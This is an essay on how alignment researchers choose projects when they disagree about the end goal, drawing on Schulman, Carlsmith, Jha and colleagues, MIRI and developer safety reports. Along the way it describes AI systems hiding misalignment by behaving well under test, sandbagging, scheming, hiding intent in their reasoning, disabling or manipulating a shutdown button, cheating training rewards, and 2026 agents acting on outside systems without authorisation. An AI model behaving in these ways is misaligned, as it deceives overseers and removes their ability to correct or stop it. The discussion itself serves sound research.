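# Choosing alignment research projects from a goal when the end goal is disputed

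## Choosing a research project from a goal

In goal-driven research, the researcher chooses a project by deciding on a result to bring about, looking for what stands in its way, and working on the obstacle that seems to matter most. Idea-driven research starts from the literature instead. The researcher reads about a method, sees how to improve it, and tries the improvement.

AI alignment researchers study how to make AI systems act as people intend, though they dispute exactly what "alignment" covers. They also disagree about the end goal of their work, so a project that looks urgent under one goal can look like a distraction under another. This makes it hard for them to follow the advice to start from a goal. That advice developed in machine learning, where researchers can usually say what success would look like.

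### Schulman's distinction

*An Opinionated Guide to ML Research* (Schulman, 2020) describes the two ways of deciding what to work on next. John Schulman co-founded OpenAI and, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, led the creation of ChatGPT. He wrote the guide in December 2017 for the OpenAI Fellows programme and posted it on his website on 24 January 2020. It still circulates as advice to students, and Heinonen (2025), at Aalto University, recommends it.

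An idea-driven researcher follows one part of the literature. After reading a paper that shows how to do some task X, they think of a way to do X better and test it in their next project. A goal-driven researcher starts with a goal, something AI cannot yet do, and works on the problems that must be solved to reach it. They read the literature to find a range of methods to try on the goal, then develop new methods that improve on them.

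Schulman grants that the two overlap, because every subfield has goals, such as detecting objects in images, and anyone who improves a detector serves that goal. He therefore adds that the goal should be more specific than that of the whole subfield, and "more like make X work for the first time than make X work better". Most of his advice depends on this qualification. The goal "detect objects better" doesn't help a researcher in object detection choose a project, because it rules out almost nothing they might do.

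Schulman recommends goal-driven research to most people. His main worry about idea-driven research is duplication, since researchers around the world read the same papers and arrive at similar ideas, so another group may well publish first. Avoiding this takes an exceptionally deep understanding of the subject and an unusual point of view, which few people can count on having. A specific goal makes an unusual point of view easier to get, because it leads researchers to questions that nobody else is asking. Schulman also finds goals more motivating over a long project and better suited to teams, since several people can work on different parts of one problem.

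Schulman's main example is the second half of his doctorate, when he wanted a simulated 3D robot to learn to run from scratch by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. He settled on policy gradient methods, which directly adjust the robot's controller to raise the expected reward. DeepMind then published striking results on Atari games using Q-learning, which estimates the value of each possible action, and many researchers switched to improving that technique. Schulman had already tried Q-learning and judged it a poor fit for locomotion, so he kept working on policy gradients. The work that followed included trust region policy optimization and later proximal policy optimization, which he counts among his best-known results.

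The lasting results of this work were general methods, which mattered more than the robot itself. Similarly, in the first half of his doctorate, Schulman's goal was to get a robot to tie knots in rope, and the most influential product was a technique for planning motions. He therefore warns against taking a goal too literally. There is probably a dull way to make one robot run without teaching anyone anything, so he advises researchers to restrict themselves to solutions that could work on other problems too.

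The evidence for this is thin. Schulman reports on his own successful career, and people whose goals turned out to be unreachable seldom write guides. Mukherjee, in *Chase capability*, agrees with him after a month as an intern at the Arc Institute, a biology research centre, and adds an argument from the mathematician Richard Hamming. A drunken sailor who takes n steps, each randomly to the left or right, ends up about √n steps from where he began. If something draws him in one direction, the distance grows in proportion to n. After 10,000 random steps he is only about 100 steps away, so even a mild pull makes a large difference over a working life. The arithmetic is sound, but it measures only how far the sailor gets, not whether he went in the right direction, which is what alignment researchers disagree about.

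Another objection is that planning research from a goal steers people away from important discoveries, as one researcher argued in the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a late 2025 post by the Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of models. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had the theories. If that is right, goal-driven research suits problems whose outline people can already see, but it remains unclear whether alignment is one of them.

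### What a goal has to supply

A goal can guide the choice of projects only if it lets researchers rank the candidates, test for success, and tell when to stop. Funders ask for much the same. DARPA's *The Heilmeier Catechism*, eight questions by a former director of the American defence research agency, covers what difference success would make, how long the work will take, and what the mid-term and final "exams" are.

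In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) named two obstacles to getting a robot to run: learning took a very large number of trial runs, and progress was unsteady because the data changed as the controller changed. A better way of estimating how much an action helped cuts the number of runs, so it comes before any project that addresses neither obstacle. A different goal would have led to a different order. The goal also made some fashionable methods a lower priority. The team found that judging an action by its result one step later gave badly biased estimates, and expected similar trouble from methods that relied on Q-functions. Other groups were getting such methods to work at the time, but on control problems with far fewer dimensions.

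The test was a formula. At each hundredth of a second the simulated biped earned

reward = v − 10⁻⁵ |u|² − 10⁻⁵ |f|² + 0.2

where v is forward speed, u the torques at the joints and f the force of impacts. A run ended after 20 seconds, or earlier if the robot's centre of mass dropped below 0.8 metres. The constant 0.2 is there because without it the penalties might have taught the robot to end each run as fast as possible, so even this test needed some care. But once the formula was in place, the team could compare any two settings by plotting how quickly each improved, averaged over nine runs of about two hours each.

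It was easy to tell when the robot project had succeeded. After 1,000 rounds of learning, equivalent to 5.8 days of practice, the robot had a fast, smooth gait and effectively no longer fell, which anyone could check by watching the video. Even with a goal like this, it is harder to know when to give up. Schulman writes that one wrong detail can make a good idea show no sign of working, while other ideas will fail however long one works on them. In his experience, people switch to something else too often.

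Some goals in machine learning don't make clear when they have been met. Gordon (2020), in *Personal Research Goals*, credits Schulman's guide with a distinction that had taken him a year and a half of his doctorate to work out, then lists his own goals. One is to make a text adventure game "more semantically coherent and game-like", which doesn't specify how coherent the game must be. Another is to develop more compression methods with provable guarantees. A proof settles whether each method works, but one can always look for another method.

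A clear measure of progress can sometimes make up for the lack of a defined endpoint. Mukherjee cites Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, whose task at the Chinese company Baidu was to build the best speech recogniser he could. By Schulman's standard, that is a "work better" goal. Amodei tried adding layers and training for longer, saw very regular improvements, and traces his later work on scaling to those results.

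### What alignment lacks

Alignment lacks much of this, starting with the object of study, since the systems that matter most may not exist yet. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says its authors expect future models to differ from today's in many ways, so they can rarely study what they care about directly. Schulman's team learned its obstacles by watching a robot fall over, but an alignment researcher who ranks projects by their value for a future system has to guess what will go wrong with it.

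Researchers also cannot observe success in advance. Shimi (2022), in *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, warns about the unnoticed assumptions behind a method. A randomised survey in sociology, for instance, relies on the assumption that what is being studied does not depend on the fine structure of people's social networks. The robot experiment relies on the team being able to run the system, see it fail and try again. A simulated fall does no harm, but if the failure is a takeover, in which AI systems gain control over people against the intentions of those who built or used them, there may be no second attempt. Good behaviour up to that point would be reassuring only if the system had no reason to behave differently later.

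People also disagree about which outcome to aim for, and some doubt that there is one to reach. *What is it to solve the alignment problem* distinguishes avoiding the problem by not building superintelligent agents, which is stable only as long as nobody builds them, from handling it once they exist. *Why solving alignment is likely a category mistake* compares hoping for a solution to expecting a single paper on how to achieve geopolitical stability. On that view, alignment needs continual upkeep and has no endpoint at which to stop. Commenters on the DeepMind post who work in the field are similarly split. One complained that whole swathes of the field do not even aspire to solve misalignment. Another did not expect anything to "solve" alignment, but thought piecemeal work could still reduce the risk a great deal.

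Four candidates for the end goal cover most of the dispute:

- Align superintelligence, so that AI systems far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task still act as people intend.
- Make present deployments safe, so that the systems people already use do not deceive them, harm them or help others to harm them.
- Buy time for governance, so that governments and companies can put rules and safeguards in place before more dangerous systems arrive.
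- Enable automated alignment research, so that AI systems do most of the alignment work while people direct or check it.

A researcher can choose projects by working backward from either more time or automated research, so each competes with the other goals for the same working hours. This is true even though both are valuable mainly for what they make possible later, and so are arguably not ends in themselves.

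### From an end goal to something measurable

Nobody can run the final test, so researchers who want to work from a goal set intermediate targets. The DeepMind team's example, a project on models that behave differently when tested, shows how these targets connect to the goal.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| End goal | The final outcome that alignment research should bring about | The arrival of AI with broadly human-level abilities goes well |
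| Theory of change | The chain of steps by which a project should lead to that outcome | If people can test how aligned future models are, they can act on what they find |
| Intermediate goal (the team calls it a North Star) | A nearer result that would help towards the end goal | Models stop acting differently under test |
| Proxy task | A task, measurable on today's models, that should track progress towards the intermediate goal | Take a present model that behaves differently under test, and suppress the difference |

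The example comes from Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising that it was being tested (evaluation awareness), and it behaved well in order to pass. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to this recognition and subtracted it, and the rate rose to about 8%. Because interventions can change this rate, it offers a way to rank methods. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) points out that this simple intervention worked better than more complex ones.

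How useful the 8% figure is depends on the links between it and the end goal. The intervention only partly removed the awareness, so 8% may not be the true rate, and the researchers had to rule out that the change was a side effect of tampering with the model. The DeepMind team proposes checking any proxy task by asking whether success on it would make you believe that you had made progress on the intermediate goal. In their example of a failure, a lie detector that catches a model only when it openly writes that it is about to lie would score perfectly on a careless benchmark but miss any real deception.

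The chain in the table was also partly constructed in hindsight. According to the post, Lindsey's project began with someone wondering what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking that it was in real use. A theory of change can come after the finding, and it can end at different points. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* gives a theory of change for this style of research that ends with monitoring and control tools that have an immediate, measurable effect on safety problems. The DeepMind team extends the chain to models that nobody has built. Someone who accepts the shorter chain could call the Sonnet work finished once the tests of that model were reliable again, but on the longer chain that result is an early data point.

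## What the word alignment leaves undecided

Two researchers who can't agree on whether the Sonnet work is finished may disagree about what an aligned model is, or about what the research is for. Answering the first question doesn't settle the second. Someone with a very demanding definition of an aligned system can still decide that gaining time matters more than building one. But the two answers are related, because the definition determines which systems can be misaligned, and so whether researchers can find misalignment in products people already use or have to guess at it in systems nobody has built.

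### Three ideals under one name

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (*Position*, ICML 2026) observe that alignment is a relation between two things, so anyone who uses the word has to say what they want to align and to what. They find three ideals of alignment in the machine learning literature, each with its own pair of answers, and don't claim that the list is complete.

| Ideal | What people want to align | To what | Source of the danger |
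|---|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Locally measurable behaviour | Developers' intentions | None in particular |
| Social judiciousness | Deployed systems in realistic settings | Some outside normative standard | Competence or incompetence |
| Takeover avoidance | The target that a future, very capable system optimises for | Any target that doesn't involve takeover | Competence |

Under task reliability, a system is aligned if it does what we want. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT used the word roughly this way when it called language models misaligned with their users because they could produce untruthful, toxic or unhelpful text. Jha and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a system is misaligned to the extent that its outputs fall short of the most competent ones possible. A chess program would then be slightly misaligned whenever it played a weak move, which makes alignment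 hard to distinguish from ordinary engineering.

Social judiciousness concerns a system's effects on society. A recommender system that maximises clicks may work exactly as its designers intended and still leave its users addicted or polarised. On this view the system is misaligned, because its outputs worsen an undesirable social trend in the setting where people use it. The harm may come from biased training data or from powerful people who use a competent system for bad ends, and different projects address each cause.

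Researchers who want to prevent an AI takeover worry about what a system is optimising for. If a system much smarter than people had a goal they would reject, it would have a reason to hide that goal until people could no longer interfere. The phrase "AI alignment" first appeared in this kind of research around 2016, and other researchers later gave it other meanings.

The ideal a researcher means by "alignment" narrows the choice of end goal but doesn't settle it. Someone who means social judiciousness can find misaligned systems in use today, so most of their work is making present deployments safe. Someone who means takeover avoidance has to rely on proxy tasks. Jha and colleagues recommend a narrower term for such work, such as "preference alignment" for experiments on whether a present model has desirable preference-like states. A researcher who wants to avoid takeover could still try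 to align superintelligence, buy time or automate alignment research.

### One intervention, two verdicts

*Position* mainly argues that a realistic intervention can promote alignment in one sense and set it back in another. Its leading example is hallucination, in which a language model states something false as fact. Reducing hallucination makes a model better at its tasks and also appeals to people concerned with social judiciousness, since the model repeats less misinformation.

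Researchers worried about takeover may object to reducing hallucinations, because it makes the model more competent. This may include greater situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances. A misaligned model with more of this knowledge could scheme against its overseers more effectively, or sandbag, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Reducing hallucinations might then be undesirable without other safeguards.

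The objection's weak point is its claim that reducing false statements increases situational awareness, for which Jha and colleagues give no measurements. Whether it does probably depends on how the false statements are reduced. A model with more accurate knowledge of the world may well know more about AI companies and their tests. Training a model to admit when it doesn't know something adds fewer facts, but the model then has to keep track of the limits of its knowledge, which is also a kind of self-knowledge. The objection also applies to nearly anything else that makes models more capable, so anyone who fully accepts it has a reason to oppose a great deal of useful work on AI.

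Another example from Jha and colleagues seems stronger. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can train a model until this reasoning contains nothing objectionable. That counts as a success if the goal is task reliability. But the paper cites a 2025 warning from OpenAI researchers that such training can cause a model to hide its intent. If so, the training removes evidence that someone worried about takeover would want to keep, and it does this harm even if the model doesn't become more competent in general.

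Part of the difficulty is that developers can test for what they want more easily than for what they don't want. Let D(a) mean that the system does action a, and W(a) that its developers want it to. The two requirements are then

for every a: D(a) → W(a)

for every a: ¬W(a) → ¬D(a)

The top line requires the system to do only what its developers want, and the bottom line requires it not to do what they don't want. These are contrapositives, so they are logically equivalent. In practice, though, nobody can check every action. Developers test wanted behaviour on a fixed list of tasks, while unwanted behaviour could turn up anywhere. A model can therefore be better at mathematics and also hallucinate more, as Jha and colleagues note of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini compared with the earlier GPT-4.5. Since these are different models, the comparison shows that one measure can improve while the other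 worsens, but not that training on mathematics caused the extra hallucinations.

### Whether the ideals really compete

Jha and colleagues answer three objections, with mixed success. One is that the ideals are all parts of a single broad ideal, or that people who rank them differently disagree only about values. They reply to the first version that if an intervention helps one ideal and harms another, the two are incompatible, like "red all over" and "green all over". That doesn't follow, because a drug can help the heart and damage the kidneys, and doctors still use one idea of health that covers both organs. A broad ideal of alignment could work the same way, but it wouldn't help much in choosing a project, because researchers would still have to decide how much weight to give each part.

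They point out that almost nobody wants an AI takeover, and conclude that people who put another ideal first must find takeover implausible, which is a disagreement about facts rather than values. This is surely true of some people. But a person can think takeover fairly likely and work on something else because they see no way to prevent it, or because they give more weight to harms that people are suffering now. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes a common complaint that work on existential risk takes talent, money and attention away from harms that already fall mostly on marginalised groups. This complaint combines an estimate of how likely catastrophe is with a view about who should have to wait. Evidence could change the estimate, but probably not the view.

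A more modest objection is that the ideals differ in principle but rarely conflict in practice. Jha and colleagues accept that some projects serve several ideals, among them filtering training data and having outsiders evaluate models. They reply that "evaluation" covers very different things, so an official might order an audit for demographic bias when the concern was whether a model could copy itself, or the reverse. This conflict is weaker than the one over hallucination, because an audit for bias uses up time and money but doesn't make takeover more likely. That is reason enough for someone choosing a project to care which ideal is at stake, but it doesn't show that pursuing one ideal sets back another. Jha and colleagues also found no argument for broad agreement in the literature, and they ask anyone who claims it to provide one. But their own handful of examples, several of them hypothetical,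 can't show how often conflicts occur either.

The remaining objection is that the paper has no data. The reply is that researchers need to know what would count as a conflict before they can count conflicts, which is fair as far as it goes. Jha and colleagues then propose two questions for later research:

- At what rates do interventions that reduce hallucination also increase capabilities relevant to scheming or deception?
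- Does better situational awareness go with a greater capacity for sandbagging on safety evaluations?

They report no results on either. To answer the hallucination question, researchers would have to take one model, reduce its hallucinations by several methods, and run the same tests for scheming before and after each. Comparing an old model with a new one wouldn't be enough, because the new one may be better at everything. The Sonnet 4.5 result is related to the sandbagging question, since that model recognised tests more often and behaved better on them. But it concerned the model's behaviour, whereas sandbagging means hiding what a model can do.

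### Avoiding, handling and solving

People who agree on preventing takeover can still mean different things by success. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about risks from advanced AI, tried to define it in notes from August 2024 and again in a revised essay from February 2025, *What is it to solve the alignment problem*. The essay gives four conditions for success. Safety means no takeover happens. Benefits means people could obtain the main benefits of superintelligence if they chose to. Creation means somebody has built superintelligent agents, and elicitation means people can safely get those agents to use their main beneficial abilities.

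An outcome without safety is a failure. If the outcome is safe, people may have avoided the problem, handled it or solved it. So far they have avoided it by not building superintelligent agents. For Carlsmith, handling it means that such agents exist but people can't safely use their main abilities, perhaps because they can trust the agents only with mathematics or only in a very restrictive setting. People have solved the problem if all four conditions hold.

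People who merely avoid or handle the problem might still get the benefits through, for example, narrow systems, large numbers of fast agents only somewhat better than humans, or enhanced human minds. Carlsmith calls staying safe without the benefits "costly non-failure", and he would accept it if necessary.

These outcomes call for different work. A researcher who wants to avoid the problem might study how to get the benefits from less dangerous systems, or how to ensure that nobody builds the dangerous kind. Handling it requires containment and finding out which tasks are safe to delegate. Solving it also requires influencing what the agents are trying to do. Carlsmith concentrates on solving, mainly because he thinks people might well build superintelligent agents quite soon, though he allows that avoiding the problem could have been preferable. His choice of project therefore depends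 on a forecast as well as on what he wants.

His definition is weaker than it sounds. It doesn't require that the systems share human values, and meeting it doesn't guarantee safety even for the next few decades. One developer might solve the problem when a rogue system is already loose, or when less careful rivals hold most of the power, so someone whose end goal is to prevent takeover would still have work to do.

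### Six settings of a safety goal

Carlsmith (2024), in *What is it to solve the alignment problem? (Notes)*, breaks any AI safety goal into six components. For each component, the table gives his setting, an alternative setting, and the kind of work the alternative would favour. The last column is illustrative and isn't his.

| Component | Carlsmith's setting | A different setting, and the work it favours |
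|---|---|---|
| Capability profile | An agent that plans far ahead, with vastly superhuman general abilities | Agents slightly better than people: methods that need to work only on models closer to today's |
| Safety properties | It doesn't cause or join a bad takeover | It also does no social harm: audits for bias and misuse |
| Elicitation | People can get enough from it to contribute significantly to the main benefits | People need only alignment research from it: ways to obtain and check that one product |
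| Competitiveness | No rival causes a takeover by building something less safe | It keeps up with even the most reckless rival: cheaper safety methods |
| Verification | Strictly speaking, none | High confidence before use: better tests and study of models' inner workings |
| Scaling | Strictly speaking, none beyond this system | The methods work on every later system: general theory |

Competitiveness has the clearest effect on project choice. Suppose a safety method makes a system run 10% slower, which Carlsmith describes in his notes as compatible with getting the main benefits. If safety has to survive competition from extremely incautious developers, 10% may be too much, and the most useful project is one that reduces the slowdown. If it has to survive only the competition that actually exists, the method may already be good enough. In that case, rules that slow rivals down serve the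 same purpose as a faster method, so a governance project can replace a technical one.

Carlsmith doesn't require verification because a system can be safe without anyone knowing it. He still thinks verification matters a great deal, and he distinguishes checking an output from checking the process that produced it. Anyone can check two proposed factors of a number by multiplying them, whoever supplied them, but a long argument about how to train the next model is much harder to judge by reading it. Researchers who expect people to remain able to check outputs, perhaps with help from AI, have reason to improve those checks. Researchers who expect people to lose that ability early have more reason to study how models reach their answers.

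On scaling, he asks only for safe access to the least powerful kind of superintelligence, which could then help people decide whether and how to go further. He argues in the later essay that if it can't find a safe way to go further, people working now wouldn't have found one either. Methods that will eventually stop working are therefore worth developing. A researcher who doubts that the early systems will be trustworthy should be less satisfied with such methods, because any flaw in those systems could carry over into the ones they help build.

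### Human values or users' intentions

Definitions of alignment also differ over whether a system should act on good values or do what particular people intend. Jha and colleagues quote published definitions of both kinds. A system can often do both, because most people's requests are harmless, but not when someone asks for something terrible. *What is it to solve the alignment problem* gives the example of a dictator who hands his army to an AI general, which then invades a neighbouring country as he intended. The general is aligned with its user's intentions and has not gone rogue in Carlsmith's sense. It would go rogue if it started to ignore the dictator's orders, even if it did so because its values were better than his.

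The main attraction of aligning systems with people's intentions is that developers can correct mistakes. If a system follows instructions fairly well, they can tell it to stop, explain itself or accept further training, so their first attempt needn't be perfect. A system that acts on its own values might resist correction, which matters a great deal if those values are slightly wrong. But aligning a system with people's intentions makes its safety depend on whoever gives the instructions.

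CaML, a group that polls researchers on disputed questions in alignment, notes that good values could make a system easier to correct and reduce the harm if people lost control of it. It also notes that giving a system specific values might make losing control more likely.

The most ambitious version of value alignment would give a superintelligence the values people would hold after unlimited reflection. Carlsmith doubts this is necessary. He thinks an AI that answers questions honestly would probably be enough if people could make a system's actions depend on the answers, because they could ask it whatever they had hoped those ideal values would settle.

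A researcher who agrees with him might work on honesty, ambiguous instructions and acceptance of shutdown, while others look for ways to stop people giving such a system terrible orders. Someone aiming at shared values has to ask whose values to use when people disagree, and whether a model that has learned them will apply them sensibly in new situations.

### How far anyone has measured the division

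The largest measurement compares research on AI safety with research on AI ethics, which roughly match takeover avoidance and social judiciousness, respectively. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keyword lists and a language model to select the 6,442 papers on safety or ethics, which had 20,690 authors. Only 9.5% of the papers used keywords from both lists.

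They then built a co-authorship network of the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers. By their measure, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. They could connect 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher within five co-authorship steps, compared with 21.5% when they assigned the labels at random.

Jha and colleagues mistakenly cite Roytburg and Miller's co-authorship result as evidence about citations. Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship because they consider citations a noisy sign of influence, and they caution that co-authorship measures social separation. The two communities might read each other's work closely without ever writing together.

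Some other numbers make the gap look smaller. About half of the authors in the network (51%) had a mixed record, although a few keywords from the other list could be enough to earn that label. The most connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the communities, compared with 52.9% when the labels were shuffled. Most of that concentration therefore seems to come from the shape of the network and has little to do with the split between safety and ethics.

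A map of who works with whom also cannot show whether their aims conflict, as Jha and colleagues point out, so they consider the proposals in *Mind the Gap!* for uniting the fields premature. However, one of those proposals is a benchmark that could provide some of the missing evidence. It requires a model to resist attempts to break its safeguards and treat demographic groups fairly at the same time. If developers kept having to give up one for the other, the benchmark would have measured a conflict between the two aims.

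The comparison is also too coarse to separate the four end goals, since a paper on aligning superintelligence and one on automating alignment research would both count as safety. Surveys distinguish the goals somewhat better. In 2024, about 125 alignment researchers answered a survey that the company AE Studio advertised on the online forums LessWrong and the EA Forum. According to *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, they were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability, less enthusiastic about having AI systems solve alignment, and even less so about theory. Roughly two-thirds supported pausing or slowing AI development.

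These answers are mostly about methods. A researcher might favour evaluations because they make present products safer or because governments could base rules on them, and the ranking doesn't show which. The support for a pause shows that many people who do technical work also want more time, so a person's project is a poor guide to their end goal. The answers are from 2024, and opinions about automated research may have changed since then.

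*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) is based on 17 semi-structured interviews. Not every topic came up in every interview, so its counts give only the minimum number of people who held a view and can't be converted into shares. CaML has put its questions to a panel of 15 alignment researchers and promised a report comparing their answers with those of a wider community. None of these sources gives the share of alignment researchers who support each of the four end goals.

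Anyone polling to find those shares would have to define the terms first. One person commenting on the CaML questions wrote that their answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on the definitions, and another had changed an answer considerably after learning what a question meant.

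## Two goals about the systems themselves: superintelligence and present deployments

Researchers who want to align superintelligence and those who want to make present deployments safe both work on how AI systems behave. They may use the same methods and even work for the same company, but they have different systems in mind when they judge whether a method is good enough.

Anthropic employs people working toward each goal. Its public benefit report lists "The technical problems of AI safety are solved" as an objective. In *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved*, Davis sets that objective beside a September 2026 remark by Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at the company. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10% and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

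### Aligning superintelligence

Success would be a superintelligence that still acts as people intend once they can no longer force it to. Nobody can test for that today, so people who hold this goal ask whether a method would keep working as the system became more capable, even if the system tried to get around it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) make the best-known case for this standard in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They point out that developers don't write down what a modern AI system should want. Developers adjust billions of numbers until the system's behaviour scores well in training, and many different goals could produce the same good scores. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar provided energy. The gap between the taste and its purpose hardly mattered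 until people were clever enough to invent sweeteners with almost no energy. If AI training works similarly, the gap between what a system wants and what its developers rewarded may show only when the system is powerful enough to act on it. The comparison is imperfect, because developers can inspect and retrain their systems in ways that evolution couldn't.

On this view, a method that fails at the highest capability may be worth little. Suppose developers keep a system in line by having people grade its work. This works while the graders can tell good work from bad. Once they can't, training rewards whatever looks good to them, so the method starts to encourage the deception it was supposed to prevent. By then, the early success of grading may have led the developers to build much more capable systems than they otherwise would have.

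That argument assumes people go past the point where the method stops working. The method would still have been very valuable if they stopped there, or if systems at that level supplied a better one, as Carlsmith hopes. Yudkowsky and Soares expect neither to happen without an international agreement to stop.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that there may be no second attempt, because a system that could overpower people would have reason to stop them from correcting it. Developers have to test their methods before any system is that powerful, and the results have to hold afterwards. They compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach for repairs after launch.

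Testing weaker systems helps less than one might expect. Each clean test changes the odds that a system is aligned by the ratio

P(behaves well | aligned) / P(behaves well | misaligned)

If a misaligned system misbehaved in one test out of five, ten independent clean tests would multiply the odds that a system was aligned by 1/0.8¹⁰, or about nine. But a misaligned system that understood its position would behave well in every test until it could win, so no number of clean tests would change the odds. How much this matters depends on how consistently a system can hide its misalignment. Misbehavior that people can see is still useful evidence.

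If tests can't give enough confidence in a method, that confidence has to come from understanding why the method works. Designers of a space probe can use mechanics to calculate what will happen somewhere they have never been. Alignment researchers have no comparable theory of agents. They can't say precisely what it means for a system to have a goal, whether it will keep that goal as it learns or builds successors, or how it could pursue a goal and still accept correction. Soares and Benja Fallenstein organised MIRI's 2014 research agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, around questions like these, and the programme became known as agent foundations.

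*Corrigibility* (2015), by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, is a good example of the work. They wanted an agent that does its job but lets people switch it off. The obvious design scores the agent on its job if nobody presses the off button, and on shutting down if somebody does. But if the agent expects 10 points from the job and 1 from shutting down, it gains by disabling the button. If shutting down is worth more, it gains by getting someone to press the button.

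One proposed repair is to compensate the agent for the difference. Let N be the score it expects if nobody presses the button, S the score it expects from shutting down if somebody does, and p the probability of a press. If the agent receives an extra N − S after a press, its expected score is

(1 − p)N + p(S + N − S) = N

The probability p has dropped out, so the agent no longer gains by making a press more or less likely. But it doesn't gain by keeping the button working either. It plans as though nobody will ever press it, and if it builds another machine, it has no reason to include a button. Soares and colleagues left the problem open. Still, the flaw affects any agent that maximises this score, whether it is slightly or vastly cleverer than people, and someone aiming at superintelligence wants results that general.

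By this standard, training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, auditing it for bias, and fixing a fault in this year's test environment all have low priority. Someone with this goal can think this work is worthwhile and still leave it to others, because companies lose customers over visible failures and so have their own reasons to fix them. Companies don't have that incentive to work on the shutdown problem, since customers don't complain about it.

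MIRI used to put theory first, but in January 2024 it announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Its agent foundations researchers left later that year to continue their work independently.

### Making present deployments safe

Success for this goal is easier to recognise. The systems in use would cause little harm, and when something went wrong, somebody would notice and could stop it. A good project makes failures rarer or less harmful, and produces something people can use soon. Developers' safety teams hold this goal because they think today's systems are already dangerous and that making them safe is practice for stronger ones, while researchers on social harms want to end present harm for its own sake.

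Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* gives the developers' version. The company wants its models not to cause harm autonomously and to behave consistently in line with its constitution, the document that describes how they should act.

Developers still have to decide how far ahead to look. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's choice. The paper considers only severe harms, meaning incidents serious enough to significantly harm humanity, because nobody can wait to see one before deciding how to prevent it. Developers therefore face what the paper calls an evidence dilemma, because they have to prepare before there is clear evidence that a system has the relevant abilities. Google DeepMind responds by working on risks when it can foresee how they would arise. The most capable system it plans for matches or exceeds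 the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It leaves the new risks of superintelligence and the possibility that a system's goals drift over time to future work.

They then divide the risks by how the harm comes about, and take on only two of the four kinds.

| Risk | How the harm comes about | Whether the team works on it |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user tells the system to do harm, against the developer's wishes | Yes |
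| Misalignment | The system knowingly does harm that the developer didn't intend | Yes |
| Mistakes | The system does harm without realising it | No: ordinary testing and gradual release should make severe cases much less likely |
| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or systems interact badly, and changing any one of them wouldn't have prevented it | No: these often require new norms or institutions, which a developer can't easily supply |

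Shah and colleagues plan two defences against misalignment. The first is to train the model well, using AI to help people judge its work. The second is to limit the model's access and monitor it constantly, as one would an employee who might be a spy, because the training may have failed. They think powerful systems could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they mainly choose measures that developers can quickly add to their existing methods for building models.

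The team is preparing for systems more capable than those it had in 2025, so its plan covers more than today's products. The plan still belongs with present deployments because the team ranks projects by whether they would work on the next few generations of the same technology. A researcher who cared only about superintelligence would object to that limit.

In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic acted on outside computer systems without authorisation, and both companies changed their priorities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes how the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also began to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and it moved safety and alignment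 work first when it transferred research to more secure computers. The new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers.

By 28 September, OpenAI was saying in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It had paused training again that month after another incident, and resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI accepts that the new requirements slow down releases.

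Anthropic had begun to change its practices before its incidents came to light. In April, it froze changes for about a month to its production training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise. It flagged more than 10% of these environments for problems such as rewards a model could earn by cheating. That spring it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. After the incidents, it paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

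These are the companies' own accounts, and outsiders have confirmed only some of the details. The Straits Times reports that two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

Developers also argue that they can learn some things only from deployment. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving the company's own staff limited access to a model that could work alone for very long periods. The model behaved in unwanted ways that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI withdrew it, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model and its monitoring, and restored limited access. It found that doing better on the new tests led to safer behaviour in use. A researcher with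 no deployed system to watch couldn't have written those tests, because nobody had thought of the failures.

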